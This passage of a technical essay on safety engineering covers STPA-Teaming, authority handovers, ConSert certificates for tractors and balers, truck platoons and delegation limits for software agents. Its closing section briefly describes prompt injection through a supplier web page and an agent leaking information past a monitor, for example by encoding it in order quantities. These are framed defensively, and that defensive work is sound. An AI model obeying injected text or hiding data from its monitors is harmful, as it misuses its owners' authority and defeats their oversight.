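STPA-Teaming adds nine interactions to the control structure. Four of them can cause problems even when the authority allocation stays the same. *Cognitive alignment* is agreement between the controllers' process models. In *lateral coordination*, controllers exchange information or plans without one commanding the other. In *mutually closing control loops*, controllers complete each other's work, for instance when one steers a robot and another reports its position. *Shared authority* means more than one controller may command the same process.

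The remaining five concern change. Überlingen provides examples of several, although the investigators did not use these terms.

*Transfer of authority* moves the right to command a function from one controller to another. Shortly before the TCAS warning, the Boeing's copilot, who was flying, handed control to the captain to go to the lavatory. The captain confirmed one second later, so the handover itself worked correctly. But the captain then had to do both pilots' work during the emergency, which helps explain why 23 seconds passed between the TCAS command and the crew's report to Zurich. An analyst should therefore ask whether the handover message arrives and what else the new controller will have to do.

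*Dynamic authority* means that what a controller may do grows or shrinks during operation, whether or not authority passes to or from another controller. For example, the warehouse robot's permitted speed falls as a person approaches, but no other controller gains authority. The typical hazard is that a controller acts on outdated information about its own authority.

With *dynamic hierarchy*, who commands whom changes during operation. Suppose the lead robot in a convoy loses its radio link and another robot takes over as leader. When the link returns, both may give orders. It can also be unclear which person is in command. The Tupolev operator's documents named the pilot in the left seat as pilot in command, while the aviation ministry's documents named the instructor in the right seat. The BFU concluded that the instructor was pilot in command, and did not list the discrepancy as a cause.

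*Dynamic membership* means that controllers, or the machines they control, join and leave the system. Two controllers were on duty in Zurich that night, but one went to rest at about 21:15, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The other had to manage two workstations and two radio frequencies, and soon also had to handle an unexpected late arrival at another airport. When a member leaves, the analyst has to trace each of its tasks to a new holder and check that the new holder has the capacity for it.

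*Dynamic connectivity* refers to links between controllers that come and go. About two minutes before the collision, a controller in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two aircraft and tried to telephone Zurich, but couldn't get through. The person who had noticed the problem could not reach the person with authority to solve it, even though nobody's authority had changed.

### Unsafe combinations of control actions

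STPA-Teaming replaces the single unsafe control action with an *unsafe combination of control actions*. If each of *n* controllers can provide or withhold each of *m* actions, there are 2^(*nm*) combinations. Two controllers and two actions give 16 combinations, and three controllers and three actions give 512.

A simplified version of the Überlingen collision is an example of the smaller case. The two controllers are Zurich air traffic control and TCAS, counting the two coordinated TCAS units as one. The two actions are telling the Tupolev to descend and telling the Boeing to descend. If the crews obey every order to descend, the 16 combinations lead to four results.

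| Result | Combinations | Hazardous on crossing courses at the same height? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither aircraft descends | 1 | Yes |
| Only the Tupolev descends | 3 | No |
| Only the Boeing descends | 3 | No |
| Both descend | 9 | Yes |

In seven of the nine combinations in the last row, at least one controller directs both aircraft to descend. An analyst studying that controller alone would notice the mistake. In the other two, each controller directs a different aircraft to descend, and either command would have been sound on its own. One of these two combinations is the accident, which the analyst can find only by comparing the controllers' commands.

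The table also shows how abstraction reduces the work. Kopeikin uses an algorithm based on abstraction to manage the number of combinations and automate part of the search. The idea is to judge what the team does as a whole before asking who does it. With three controllers and three actions, there are only eight results at team level, because for each action, either somebody provides it or nobody does. The result in which the team provides all three actions covers 343 of the 512 combinations. If that result is harmless regardless of who acts, the analyst can rule out all 343 with one judgement.

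An abstraction that is too coarse can hide a hazard. For example, "somebody is driving the robot" is true whether one controller is driving it or two are. If duplicate commands matter, the analyst can record whether zero, one or several controllers provide each action. This gives 3^3 = 27 patterns, still far fewer than 512. The analyst also needs to record the context of each pattern, because two descending aircraft don't endanger each other when they are a hundred miles apart.

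Timing hazards need a separate list. Kopeikin and colleagues set out eight orderings for two controllers and two actions, in which one controller starts or ends an action before the other controller starts or ends the other action. In a handover, both controllers deal with the same action, and the order in which one stops and the other starts is critical.

### A handover at the loading dock

Suppose the hypothetical warehouse robot leaves the aisles at 1.5 metres per second and heads for a loading dock. A fleet controller commands its speed in the aisles, and a dock controller with its own sensors takes over at a line on the floor.

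A *gap* occurs if the fleet controller stops commanding before the dock controller starts. If the gap lasts 0.8 seconds and the robot keeps following its last command, it travels 1.2 metres while neither controller can stop it.

An *overlap* occurs if the dock controller starts commanding the robot before the fleet controller stops. Suppose the dock controller detects a pedestrian and commands a halt. The fleet controller, whose sensors don't cover the dock, then sends its routine command to travel at 1.5 metres per second. If the robot follows the latest message, it drives towards the pedestrian again.

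A transfer can also be *mistimed* without any gap or overlap. If control passes to the dock controller three metres before the line, where racks block its sensors, the dock controller will run the robot for two seconds without being able to detect people in its path. Exactly one controller is in charge throughout, so a check that only counts controllers would miss the error.

A designer can rarely make one controller's authority end at the exact moment the other's begins, but can choose whether to risk an overlap or a gap for each action. It is usually harmless for both controllers to have permission to stop the robot, but for driving a gap is better, provided the robot brakes by itself when it receives no valid command. The handover should therefore treat permission to stop and permission to drive separately. A lease, under which the fleet controller's authority expires unless renewed, would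 also limit an overlap if the message ending that authority got lost.

The team then looks for causes, which in STPA-Teaming means looking first inside each controller, then at the nine interactions, and then at other causes. The overlap might arise because a radio link dropped (dynamic connectivity), or because the fleet controller's process model still showed the robot in the aisle (cognitive alignment). Either cause could lead the team to require that the fleet controller not command a robot it has released until the dock controller returns it. Such requirements later serve as claims in the assurance case.

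### Evidence from aircraft and drone swarms

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but Kopeikin also developed the method, and a second analysis of any system is likely to find something new. Johnson found that STPA-Coordination gave insights beyond those of an official hazard analysis for bringing uncrewed aircraft into military and civil operations, but that comparison has the same weaknesses. A fairer test would give separate teams the same system and the same number of hours, with a different method for each team.

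In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), Bishop applied STPA-Teaming to a concept for laser links between aircraft. The loss was a broken link, which Bishop traced to flawed coordination in some scenarios and to individual components in others. The study shows that another analyst can use the method before a detailed design exists. However, Bishop and Kopeikin had the same supervisor, so the study is not fully independent of Kopeikin's thesis.

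Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, from drone light shows to collision avoidance, to find out how common the nine interactions are. Among these, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. The researchers caution that the analysis is not representative of all systems, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how often authority changes across aviation. They also separate controllers that engineers designed together from those that first "meet in the field", as a tractor and baler may.

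In the most recent application, the people change roles. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, applies STPA-Coordination to a five-day course that certifies drone operators. The trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between two roles. The mission operator assigned tasks, while the vehicle operator handled launches, landings and batteries. The study used voice logs, system messages and debriefings, and focused on two sessions on 1 February 2024. Strong gusts interrupted one of them.

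Operators sometimes could not tell whether a message was a command or a suggestion from a peer, especially when they were switching roles, so tasks started late. Frequent "new detection" alerts also led operators to miss other information. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but operators were unsure which sensor had priority and whether a drone would continue its task. Stensrud and colleagues propose an interface that shows each person's command authority, along with more training in changing scenarios. They write that the measures made authority clearer. Their evidence shows that the confusion occurred, but they report no measurements from before and after, so it does not show that the measures reduced the confusion.

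### How far to trust the analysis

The results depend heavily on the analysts. Wijayratne (2024) describes a team that used STPA to analyse aircraft manoeuvres. The team had little trouble defining the losses, hazards and control structure. But when they reached unsafe control actions and scenarios, they did not know where to start, struggled to agree and took so long that people lost interest. They could justify putting the same unsafe action in several categories, and they had no clear way to tell when they had finished. STPA-Teaming requires more work at these same steps.

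*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers one partial remedy, a formal structure for scenarios that is intended to guide beginners who get stuck and help reviewers find gaps. *FASR* (2026) offers another, a tool that automatically identifies unsafe control actions from an engineering model. Such tools should reduce clerical errors and analysis time, but someone still has to build the model, and a tool cannot find a conflict with a controller that the model leaves out.

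The effort also grows steeply, even with abstraction. Adding a fourth controller and a fourth action raises the number of combinations from 512 to 65,536. Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that complete analysis is infeasible for complex systems and that STPA wrongly assumes designers can identify most hazards in advance. Harel proposes defining a limited number of operating scenarios and checking during operation that every component is using the same one. If the system could not tell which scenario applied, it would switch to a mode that permits only conservative actions.

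Harel's proposal would add protection at runtime and catch some authority mismatches that nobody foresaw. But designers would still have to study handovers and choose the scenarios in advance, and the conservative mode would need its own hazard analysis. Harel acknowledges that the extension makes the analysis considerably more complex and that switching between scenarios is a critical weak point.

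STPA-Teaming also does not prove that a team has found every hazard. Once the team has fixed the controllers and actions, the method lists every combination of providing and withholding those actions. But the contexts and causes are open-ended, and the list leaves out any controller or link that is missing from the control structure. A diagram of Überlingen without TCAS would yield a complete list of combinations for the controllers it showed and still miss the accident. Reviewers should therefore spend at least as much time looking for missing controllers and links as checking the combinations.

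This matters most when the control structure changes. An analyst can represent such changes using dynamic hierarchy, membership and connectivity, but someone must still specify what kinds of controller might join and what they could command. The baler's maker can do this for tractors. For software agents that start other agents, the team can analyse a class of agents under a common authority ceiling and ask what harm any number of them could do together. The list of harms may be short if the agents can only read files, but if they can change a brake controller's settings, the team has to consider every setting that any of them might write, in any order.

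## Decide when one machine may take authority over another

The baler's maker can analyse the hazards of baling with any tractor, but cannot know which tractor a farmer will use. Whether the baler may command the tractor's speed must therefore be decided when the two are hitched together. Testing every combination in advance soon becomes impractical. With 20 tractor models, 15 balers and 5 sensors, there are 1,500 combinations, and a software update to one tractor model may invalidate the test results for 75 of them.

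The computer scientist John Rushby proposed *just-in-time certification*, which moves part of the certification work into operation. It relies on *contracts*, which pair an assumption with a guarantee. For example, a brake controller might guarantee a response within 50 milliseconds, assuming its supply stays above 11 volts. Monitors check the contracts while the system runs, so an assessor no longer has to settle every condition in advance. Schneider and colleagues count Rushby among the first to use safety contracts in this way, but they point out that his proposal concerned single systems. A tractor and a baler from separate firms need contracts that fit together even though the firms write them without consulting each other.

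### Conditional safety certificates

In a 2013 article, Schneider and Trapp set out a method for deciding when one machine may take authority over another. It uses a *conditional safety certificate*, or ConSert, which is machine-readable and guarantees a safety property only while listed conditions hold. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) explains how ConSerts work.

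A *guarantee* combines an integrity level with a safety requirement that the machine will meet if the conditions hold, such as "the tractor does not accelerate from standstill without a command". A *demand* is a safety requirement that another machine has to meet. The manufacturer cannot verify it during development because the other machine is not yet known. *Runtime evidence* is any yes-or-no check made during operation, often by a runtime monitor. It might concern the surroundings, such as the temperature, or the combination of machines, such as whether their settings are compatible. ConSerts need this evidence because components that are safe individually may be unsafe together.

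A ConSert contains a Boolean function for each guarantee level of each service. The function takes the demands and the runtime evidence as true-or-false inputs, combines them through logic gates, and outputs true when the machine can give that guarantee. The levels are ranked, with 1 the best, so the machine can offer the best guarantee whose function is currently true.

Safety experts or an independent body do the difficult part in advance by checking the argument by hand, including the claim that each guarantee follows from its conditions. In the field, the machines only evaluate the formulas. They start with the *leaf systems*, which depend on no other machine's service. Each leaf checks its own runtime evidence and passes its guarantees up to the machines that rely on it. Those machines do the same, until the *root*, the application that coordinates the whole combination, can determine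 its own guarantees.

With this method, the 1,500 combinations above would need 40 certificates, one for each model. But people would also have to agree on what the certificates may contain.

### The baler's three guarantees

A round baler gathers rows of cut straw or hay, called swaths, and rolls them into bales. In the example, the baler commands the tractor's speed and steering, and a scanner on the front of the tractor measures the swath ahead. The baling application is the root. By convention among the manufacturers, the application's maker takes responsibility for the safety of the whole combination while it operates.

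One hazard is that a tractor starts moving by itself from standstill, perhaps while somebody is clearing a blockage. ISO 25119 rates such hazards by severity, controllability and exposure, as ISO 26262 does for cars. This hazard is life-threatening, and the person in the way cannot control it. Near housing, bystanders might be exposed for 1–10% of the operating time, so the standard requires performance level d. Elsewhere, exposure might be 0.1–1%, and level c is enough.

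The ConSert can use a satellite position and a map to distinguish the two situations, so the baler's maker doesn't have to assume the worst and require level d from every tractor. Let D mean that the tractor guarantees level d against unwanted acceleration from standstill, and C that it guarantees at least level c. Let P mean that position evidence places the machines away from housing, and let S stand for all the other demands, such as those on steering and the swath scanner. Schneider and colleagues describe three guarantee levels, which a designer could write as follows.

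| Guarantee | True when | What the baler may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Full | D and S | Use all automatic functions anywhere |
| 2. Restricted | C and P and S | Use all automatic functions away from housing |
| 3. Minimal | Always | Work without automatic steering or acceleration from standstill |

Suppose a farmer's tractor offers only level c. The driver uses the cab terminal to select baling with the swath scanner, and the machines connect. The scanner and the satellite receiver evaluate their certificates first, then the tractor evaluates its own. The baling application then finds that C, P and S are true and D is false, so it can offer the second guarantee. The driver activates baling and hands control of speed and steering to the baler.

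Each guarantee contains more than a single letter. The best one in the example assigns level b to the baling service as a whole and level d to particular failures. These include unwanted acceleration from standstill and late acceleration, which has a parameter of 30 seconds. The two machines can compare such entries only if an industry-wide standard defines each type of failure and its parameters.

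### What happens when the position is lost

If trees block the satellite signal, P becomes false and the second guarantee no longer holds. A level c tractor then drops to minimal automation, even in the middle of an empty plain. A level d tractor carries on as before, because P does not appear in the first function. The formula treats an unknown position like one beside a playground. This is the safe choice, although some work is lost.

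This depends on how the designer words the evidence. "The position is away from housing" becomes false when the receiver fails, but "the receiver has detected no housing" could remain true, because a failed receiver may detect nothing. If a function uses only "and" and "or" gates, and every input is worded so that a missing signal counts as false, a failure can never increase the authority it gives.

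The value of P changes at once, but the tractor takes longer to respond. If it is standing still while the baler wraps a bale, the driver only has to set it moving again. If it is following a swath at 12 km/h, it loses automatic steering while covering 3.3 metres every second, and the driver may be watching the bale. The safety concept therefore has to keep automatic steering active until the driver takes over or the tractor has stopped. The second guarantee has to hold for those few seconds, so its argument has to cover this transition as well as normal operation.

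A position can also be out of date. If the application accepts positions up to five seconds old, the tractor may have moved 17 metres since the last one, so the zones around houses on the map need at least that much extra margin. The application also has to keep evaluating its certificate while it runs. The baler paper describes an evaluation at startup, which would not detect a signal lost an hour later. Schneider and colleagues in 2024 describe continuous assessment instead.

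Wrongly reporting that a tractor is away from housing is worse than losing the signal, because the error would let a level c tractor work where level d is necessary. The receiver, the map and the software that compares them are therefore part of the safety function. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that this mechanism must be safe, but assume for the example that it can be. That is a large assumption, because a map will not show a footpath that opened last month.

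### Tractor Implement Management

Farmers can already buy machines that share control in a simpler way. *Tractor Implement Management* (TIM) lets an implement such as a baler command a tractor of another brand. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an association of machinery makers, develops its rules and tests. According to Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020), an implement can command the tractor's hydraulic valves, rear linkage, driving direction, speed, starting and stopping, and the clutch on the shaft that drives the implement (the power take-off). SDF Group had the first certified tractor and Krone the first certified implement.

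AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* describes what must happen before an implement can control a tractor. The maker first submits the machine to a conformance test, which checks that it is compatible with the shared interface. If it passes, AEF supplies a digital certificate, which the maker builds into the machine. When a tractor and an implement first connect, each checks the other's certificate and, if both are valid, they exchange a shared key. They check the key at each later start, and TIM is available only if the check succeeds.

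The certificates apply to software versions, not just to models. Future Farming's *Progress of TIM*, written before the launch, explains that every version has to pass its own test and that AEF planned a blacklist for expired, faulty, hacked or fake certificates. Part of the motive was liability. If one brand's implement signals another brand's tractor to open a hydraulic valve and this injures a bystander, either maker could be responsible. The certificates help both makers prove that they took precautions.

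Even with a valid certificate, the baler gets control only after the driver confirms on a button or screen that they know about the TIM functions and want to activate them. The tractor assigns functions individually, so an implement may receive control of speed but not steering. While TIM runs, the tractor sends a regular heartbeat signal and the status of each function, with a reason code when automatic control ends. The driver of a Kverneland baler can override the automatic process at any time. If a finished bale is ready on a slope, where it might roll away, the baler alerts the driver and pauses the release. This slope check is effectively runtime evidence, although it controls only one function of one machine and the tractor's maker doesn't need to know about it.

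In Krone's *Press Products*, the automatic sequence begins when the bale chamber is full. TIM stops the tractor, the baler wraps the bale in net, and the rear door opens to release it, then closes. Kverneland's brochure for fixed-chamber balers, *Rotoempacadoras de cámara fija*, counts ten driver steps per bale without TIM and two with it: pressing the accelerator and steering. The driver therefore still sets the tractor in motion, the action that needed level d near housing in the ConSert example. In 2020 the law restricted automatic restarting, so TIM machines of that generation were restricted everywhere in roughly the way a ConSert would restrict them only when it could not establish something better.

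| Matter to settle | TIM | ConSert |
|---|---|---|
| Whether both machines use the interface correctly | Conformance test before sale, certificate check at connection | Standard interface, which the certificates presuppose |
| How safely the tractor carries out a speed command | Each maker's own safety work before sale | Comparison of the tractor's guarantee with the baler's demand |
| Whether people may be nearby | Driver's observation | Position evidence |
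| What to do when conditions worsen | Driver stops or overrides; some machines pause a function | Fall back to the next guarantee whose conditions hold |

The certificate check at connection therefore verifies that each machine has passed the required tests and that nobody has forged its certificate. It does not compare the integrity of the tractor's speed control with what baling requires at that location. AEF limits its role to compatibility and leaves manufacturers solely responsible for the safety of their products. This division is reasonable as long as a competent person sits in the cab. Peter van der Vlugt, then AEF's chairman, told Future Farming that the risk analyses for TIM assumed a driver who could stop the machines immediately.

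Machines without a driver lack that protection. Krone and the implement maker Lemken are developing an autonomous tractor unit, and Lemken and Krone's *Sicht der Industrie* (2024) shows an extended TIM interface alongside a system that monitors the surroundings. This system has to detect what a driver would have noticed, such as a child at the edge of the field. A certificate check designed for machines with drivers would still pass if the monitoring had failed, so the autonomous unit needs a separate condition that the monitoring is working.

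### Evidence from the field

TIM has had realistic trials with mixed brands. AEF's *Machine Plugfest 2025* (2025) reports that about 100 participants brought tractors, balers, spreaders, mowers and harvesters to Warendorf, Germany, from 10 to 12 June and tested combinations in real working conditions. AEF's *Fall Plugfest 2025* (2025) describes a September session with 6 TIM servers (the tractor side) and 11 clients (the implement side), which together allow up to 66 pairs. AEF (2025) also released the guideline for a second generation of TIM, in response to market requirements that had emerged since the first generation in 2019.

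These events are good evidence that machines from competing makers can connect and work together. The reports are much weaker evidence about safety, because they do not count failed connections, wrong commands or driver interventions. Even if all 66 pairs had run for three hours without a dangerous event, those 200 or so hours of operation would show little about the faults that performance level d guards against, which should be far rarer than one in 200 hours.

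Backward compatibility affects safety once two generations of machines are in use together. AEF signs the certificates, so a new machine cannot adapt its certificate for an older partner. AEF explains that, under the guideline, the older machine therefore ignores any function in the certificate that is not in the agreed version of the connection. An unfamiliar entry then gives the newer machine no authority, which is the right default. AEF also reported a field test in 2026 of "Cooperative Machines" that communicate by radio during harvest. With radio, there is no physical coupling to make it obvious which implement is commanding which tractor.

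### Digital Dependability Identities

A ConSert contains the results of a safety argument but not the argument itself. A *Digital Dependability Identity*, or DDI, includes both. Schneider and colleagues define it as a model of a component's or system's dependability that software can analyse, combine with other models and possibly execute. It contains requirements, the argument that the product meets them, and evidence such as fault trees. The maker creates the DDI during design, issues it with the product and maintains it throughout the product's life. Schneider and colleagues call ConSerts an "embryonic" version of DDIs, limited to safety and to combining systems in the field.

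DDIs would also help suppliers before machines go into use. Carmakers may have to assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain controller in a year. If each supplier delivers a DDI in a common format, software can combine them and show which parts of the analysis a design change affects. The format lets suppliers withhold confidential details. The plan also includes a central registry where a manufacturer could check whether a new product would work safely with machines already in use.

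Researchers disagree on how much of its assurance case a machine needs to carry. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* that a list of guarantees is not enough to judge another system safe. They want machines to carry their assurance cases as models and inspect each other's. In DEIS, a European research project on DDIs, sensor data update the models that serve as evidence, and an algorithm periodically re-evaluates the assurance case. Wei and colleagues do not propose moving everything to runtime, because they think verification and hazard analysis take too much human effort to automate.

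The extra content is useful when a guarantee rests on evidence that can expire. A tractor could include the date of its last brake test, and the baler could reject a guarantee based on a three-year-old test. But a machine can only check that the parts of an argument are present and current, not whether the hazard analysis missed something. A human assessor remains responsible for that with either approach. For a baler and a tractor, a ConSert with the test date as runtime evidence would achieve much the same with less software to verify.

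### When the answer is not yes or no

Some conditions can't be judged with a simple yes or no, unlike whether a field is inside a mapped zone. Fog thickens gradually, and a camera may be 97% sure that the lane ahead is clear. *Dynamic risk assessment* estimates how dangerous the current situation is for the machine's next planned action. It complements the assessment of the machine's own capabilities, for which Schneider and colleagues use ConSerts.

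Earlier work at Fraunhofer IESE rated collision risk by severity and controllability alone, so that the same measure would work in any traffic situation. This left out weather, lighting, road layout, traffic rules and the way road users react to each other, all of which change the risk. The institute's later framework, SINADRA, includes these factors in a *Bayesian network*, a model that links uncertain facts by probabilities and updates those probabilities as observations arrive. The framework outputs a risk class for a particular behaviour. Its researchers have built a proof of concept and tools, and have applied the framework to a distributed logistics system.

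Such a model can distinguish between restarts that a Boolean input recording only "clear" would treat alike. Suppose an autonomous tractor is about to restart after releasing a bale, and there is a 2% chance that somebody is standing in its path. In daylight its sensor misses a person 5% of the time, and it reports "clear" 90% of the time when nobody is there. After a "clear" report, the chance that a person is in the path is 0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.90), or about 0.11%. If dusk raises the miss rate to 30%, the chance after the same report rises to about 0.68%, six times as high.

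The machine still has to decide whether to restart, so it must compare the probability with a threshold, which someone accountable has to set before operation. The threshold is only as reliable as the probabilities compared with it. If the true miss rate at dusk is 60%, the tractor will calculate half the real risk and be unable to detect the error.

Learned components make those probabilities harder to obtain. One remedy is an *uncertainty wrapper*, software around a learned component that estimates how likely the component's output is to be wrong in the current conditions. According to Schneider and colleagues, these estimates are often so high that the machine would react too often, and developers can reduce this problem by combining estimates from successive moments. Combining them helps if the errors are independent, but mud on a lens causes the same error in every frame, so a hundred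 frames provide little more information than one.

### Cooperating vehicles and levels of service

A scheme similar to the baler's three guarantees exists for road traffic. In a *platoon*, trucks follow each other at short distances and coordinate their braking by radio. The KARYON project, which the EU funded from 2011 to 2014, studied how cooperating cars and aircraft can remain safe when such links are unreliable. Engineers define several *levels of service* for a cooperative function and set safety rules for each level, such as how recent the data must be. A small *safety kernel* in each vehicle, separate from the complex driving software, checks the rules and selects the highest level that satisfies them. The lowest level must be safe without help from any other vehicle, just as the baler's minimal guarantee needs nothing from the tractor.

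Dropping from one level to the next is harder than selecting a level. Suppose two trucks are travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second). The second truck starts braking 0.4 seconds after the first with the radio link, but 1.2 seconds after it with radar alone. If both brake equally hard, the second truck needs a gap of about 9 metres with the link and 27 metres without it. If the link fails while the trucks are 11 metres apart, the gap is about 16 metres too short.

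The second truck is now 16 metres too close to the first. If it brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, it takes almost six seconds to open the gap, and an emergency stop by the first truck during that time could cause a collision. The safety rules for the higher level must therefore cover losing the link as well as driving with a working one. Engineers could require larger gaps from the start, or harder braking as soon as messages stop. They could also add a second radio that does not fail for the same reasons as the first.

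The failure may not affect the whole platoon. If only the first truck's radio has failed, the second and third can stay close together because they can still coordinate. If jamming cuts every link, the third truck has to open its own gap behind a truck that is already slowing, so it must brake harder than the second. A truck can't query the others over a failed link to find out which case applies. Each has to infer it from the missing messages, and all the trucks need the same rule for doing so.

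Between these fixed levels, a platoon can also widen its gaps when perception becomes uncertain, as Schneider and colleagues suggest. The platoon needs a simple rule that works immediately when a link is lost, but it has time for a more elaborate estimate when rain worsens.

### Where certificates stop helping

Certificates from different makers need a common vocabulary, but makers may use the same word to mean different things. Suppose a tractor's maker counts any speed below 0.5 km/h as standstill, while the baler's maker means wheels that do not turn at all. The tractor's guarantee appears to satisfy the baler's demand, but it may not cover a slow creep towards someone at the rear door. Guarantees are also ranked in a single list from best to worst, which cannot show that one tractor protects better against unwanted steering and another against unwanted acceleration. Schneider and colleagues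 write that more sophisticated orderings could be useful but do not exist yet.

Trusting another maker's evidence is both a technical and a commercial problem. A digital signature proves who issued a certificate and that nobody has altered it since, but the tests behind it may have been poor. The plan for DDIs includes a stated level of trust in the issuer. A baler maker that takes responsibility for the whole combination will want more, such as access to an independent assessor's report or a contract that settles who pays if a guarantee proves false. Without these, its safest commercial choice is to accept only its own brand of tractor, which would defeat the purpose of the certificates.

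The hardest problem is that machines can each keep their own safety guarantees and still be unsafe together. An engineer from the tractor maker Agco suggested to Future Farming that an automatic steering system could also act as a TIM implement. Suppose a baler commands the tractor's speed, up to 20 km/h, while a steering system commands turns with a radius of at least 6 metres. Each limit may be safe for that system's usual work, but together they allow a sideways acceleration of 5.1 metres per second squared, about half that of gravity, which could overturn a tractor on a side slope.

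A ConSert can handle this case if somebody foresees it. The speed and the turning radius would become runtime evidence about the combination, with a limit on the square of the speed divided by the radius. Both makers would have to share those values in a standard format. The ConSert would also need one root responsible for the motion as a whole, and this case has two candidates. Schneider and colleagues (2024) expect road vehicles to belong to several temporary hierarchies at once, for example a platoon and an overtaking manoeuvre. Each hierarchy may have a clear leader, but two leaders can still give the same vehicle incompatible commands, which is the kind of conflict that analysts use STPA-Teaming to look for.

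A recent robot prototype has a similar gap on a smaller scale. *Safe-ROS* (2025) places a safety system around a robot's unverified control software. In a nuclear inspection scenario, its developers tested a single requirement, that the robot stops when it gets too close to an obstacle. They concede that any claim about overall safety is limited because they have no guarantees about the combined system. Even stopping is harder to justify when two machines cooperate, because stopping one may endanger the other, as when a truck halts in the middle of a platoon.

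Tractors and trucks have few functions, and their engineers can list how speed or steering may go wrong. ConSerts depend on such a list, which software agents that pass permissions to one another rarely have.

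## Limit the authority that software agents pass to one another

A software agent chooses its own steps, so nobody can list in advance every way it could go wrong. Its owners can still limit what it reads, how much it spends and what authority it passes to other agents, and enforce those limits with a check outside the agent.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built on a large language model as a loop. The model plans a step, surrounding software called the *harness* turns the model's output into an action, and the model uses the result to plan the next step. The actions are *tool calls*, such as a database query, a payment or a message to another agent.

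The model only proposes actions. Any action that takes effect passes through ordinary software, so that software should enforce authority. Telling a model that it is a research assistant makes some proposals less likely but does not rule them out. Shajari points out that such an agent may still be able to construct a valid order for a broker.

Instructions and data also reach a language model in the same form. If an agent with permission to make payments reads a supplier's web page, text on that page can redirect it, and the agent then uses a valid permission for someone else's purpose. Security engineers call this the *confused deputy* problem. It is one reason checking an agent's credentials is not enough.

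### From roles to decisions during use

In *role-based access control*, an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as buyer or auditor, and assigns people to those roles. The system checks the role when someone opens a file or starts a payment. This suits employees whose duties change a few times a year, but it suits agents less well. The buyer role has to cover everything a purchase might need, so an agent would hold all of that authority while looking up one price.

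*Usage control* (UCON) lets a system re-evaluate a permission while an agent is using it, since the facts behind the decision may change. For example, an agent permitted to read 100 customer records for a complaint would lose access after reading the hundredth record, or earlier if the complaint closed. Researchers later built UCON into policy engines and distributed systems, and a version called UCON+ extended its treatment of delegation.

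### Authority that can only shrink

An agent should never delegate more authority to another agent than it holds itself. Security engineers call this rule *attenuation*. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) distinguishes full delegation, which passes on all of an agent's authority, from scoped delegation, which covers only some actions or resources. Scoped delegation can also carry conditions, such as a requirement that the data stay in the EU. Full delegation is the default, but it is risky. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that agent systems often lack explicit attenuation, so an agent told to summarise documents may inherit permission to change them.

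*Bounded Agents* (2026) expresses the rule as a calculation:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here S(pᵢ) is the authority of agent *i* in the chain, and ⊓ gives the overlap between what the previous agent holds and what the new agent's role allows. The surrounding infrastructure calculates this overlap, so an agent cannot gain more authority through persuasion.

Suppose the manager of the hypothetical warehouse asks a planning agent to replace a robot's worn brake. The planner delegates the purchase to a buying agent, which asks a checking agent to confirm that the part fits.

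| | Spending limit | Data it may read | Further levels of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner holds | €5,000 | Maintenance records, stock levels, supplier catalogue | 2 |
| Buyer's role allows | €8,000 | Stock levels, supplier catalogue, invoices | 3 |
| **Buyer receives** | €5,000 | Stock levels, supplier catalogue | 1 |
| Checker's role allows | €400 | Maintenance records, supplier catalogue | 2 |
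| **Checker receives** | €400 | Supplier catalogue | 0 |

The buyer cannot read invoices, because the planner had no access to pass on. The checker needs the maintenance records to find out which brake the robot uses. Its role and the planner's authority both cover those records, but the buyer, which sits between the two agents in the delegation chain, has no access to them. The planner should therefore delegate to the checker directly. Giving the buyer access just to pass it on would defeat the purpose of the rule.

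The limits in the spending column have another weakness. The planner and the buyer may each spend €5,000, so together they could spend €10,000, twice the manager's €5,000. This could happen even if each agent obeys its own limit and authority never widens along the chain. Anything that agents use up, such as money, therefore needs a shared running total as well as a limit for each agent. *Bounded Agents* proposes a budget for the whole session with six ceilings, including the depth of delegation, the number of irreversible effects and the computing cost. The infrastructure keeps count, and the ceilings can be lowered but not raised along the chain. An operator could add purchases to the budget in the same way.

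#### Carrying the limits in a token

An agent can prove its authority with a *token*, a piece of data that the receiving system can verify. Security papers often call such a token a capability, which here does not mean something the agent is able to do. According to *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), the token formats Macaroons and Biscuit let any holder add restrictions to a token but let nobody widen its scope.

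The receiving system must be able to interpret those restrictions, and should reject a token that contains one it doesn't recognise. If the planner adds "brake parts only" and the payment system ignores it, the buyer can purchase anything. Ignoring an unfamiliar entry is safe when the entry would only have granted more authority, as in Tractor Implement Management.

In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each delegating agent signs the token it issues. The verifier starts with the last agent in the chain and works back to the original grant, checking at every step the signature, whether the authority shrank, and whether anyone has revoked the token. It repeats these checks for every request, so revoking the planner's token also stops the buyer and the checker at their next request. To check whether the authority shrank, the verifier uses a copy of the giver's limits from the moment of delegation. For a later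 cut in the planner's limit to €1,000 to reach the buyer, the manager would therefore have to revoke the old token, not just issue one with a lower limit.

#### What shrinking cannot prevent

*DelegateGuard* (2026) tests its design against four alternatives, using an adaptive attacker that stays within its authority. It concludes that attenuation stops agents from gaining authority, reusing revoked authority or sending data to destinations outside their grant. But it also proves that no monitor can prevent leaks to a permitted, externally visible destination if it ignores both the content and the quantity of what agents send.

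For example, the buyer is allowed to read stock levels and send orders to the supplier. An order with the note "we have no brakes left" uses only those permissions, but it reveals to the supplier that the warehouse will accept a high price. A monitor that checks only sender, action and destination cannot distinguish this order from a harmless one. The buyer could even encode information in the number of bolts it orders. The operator therefore needs a separate check of the content and a rule about which information may leave the company.

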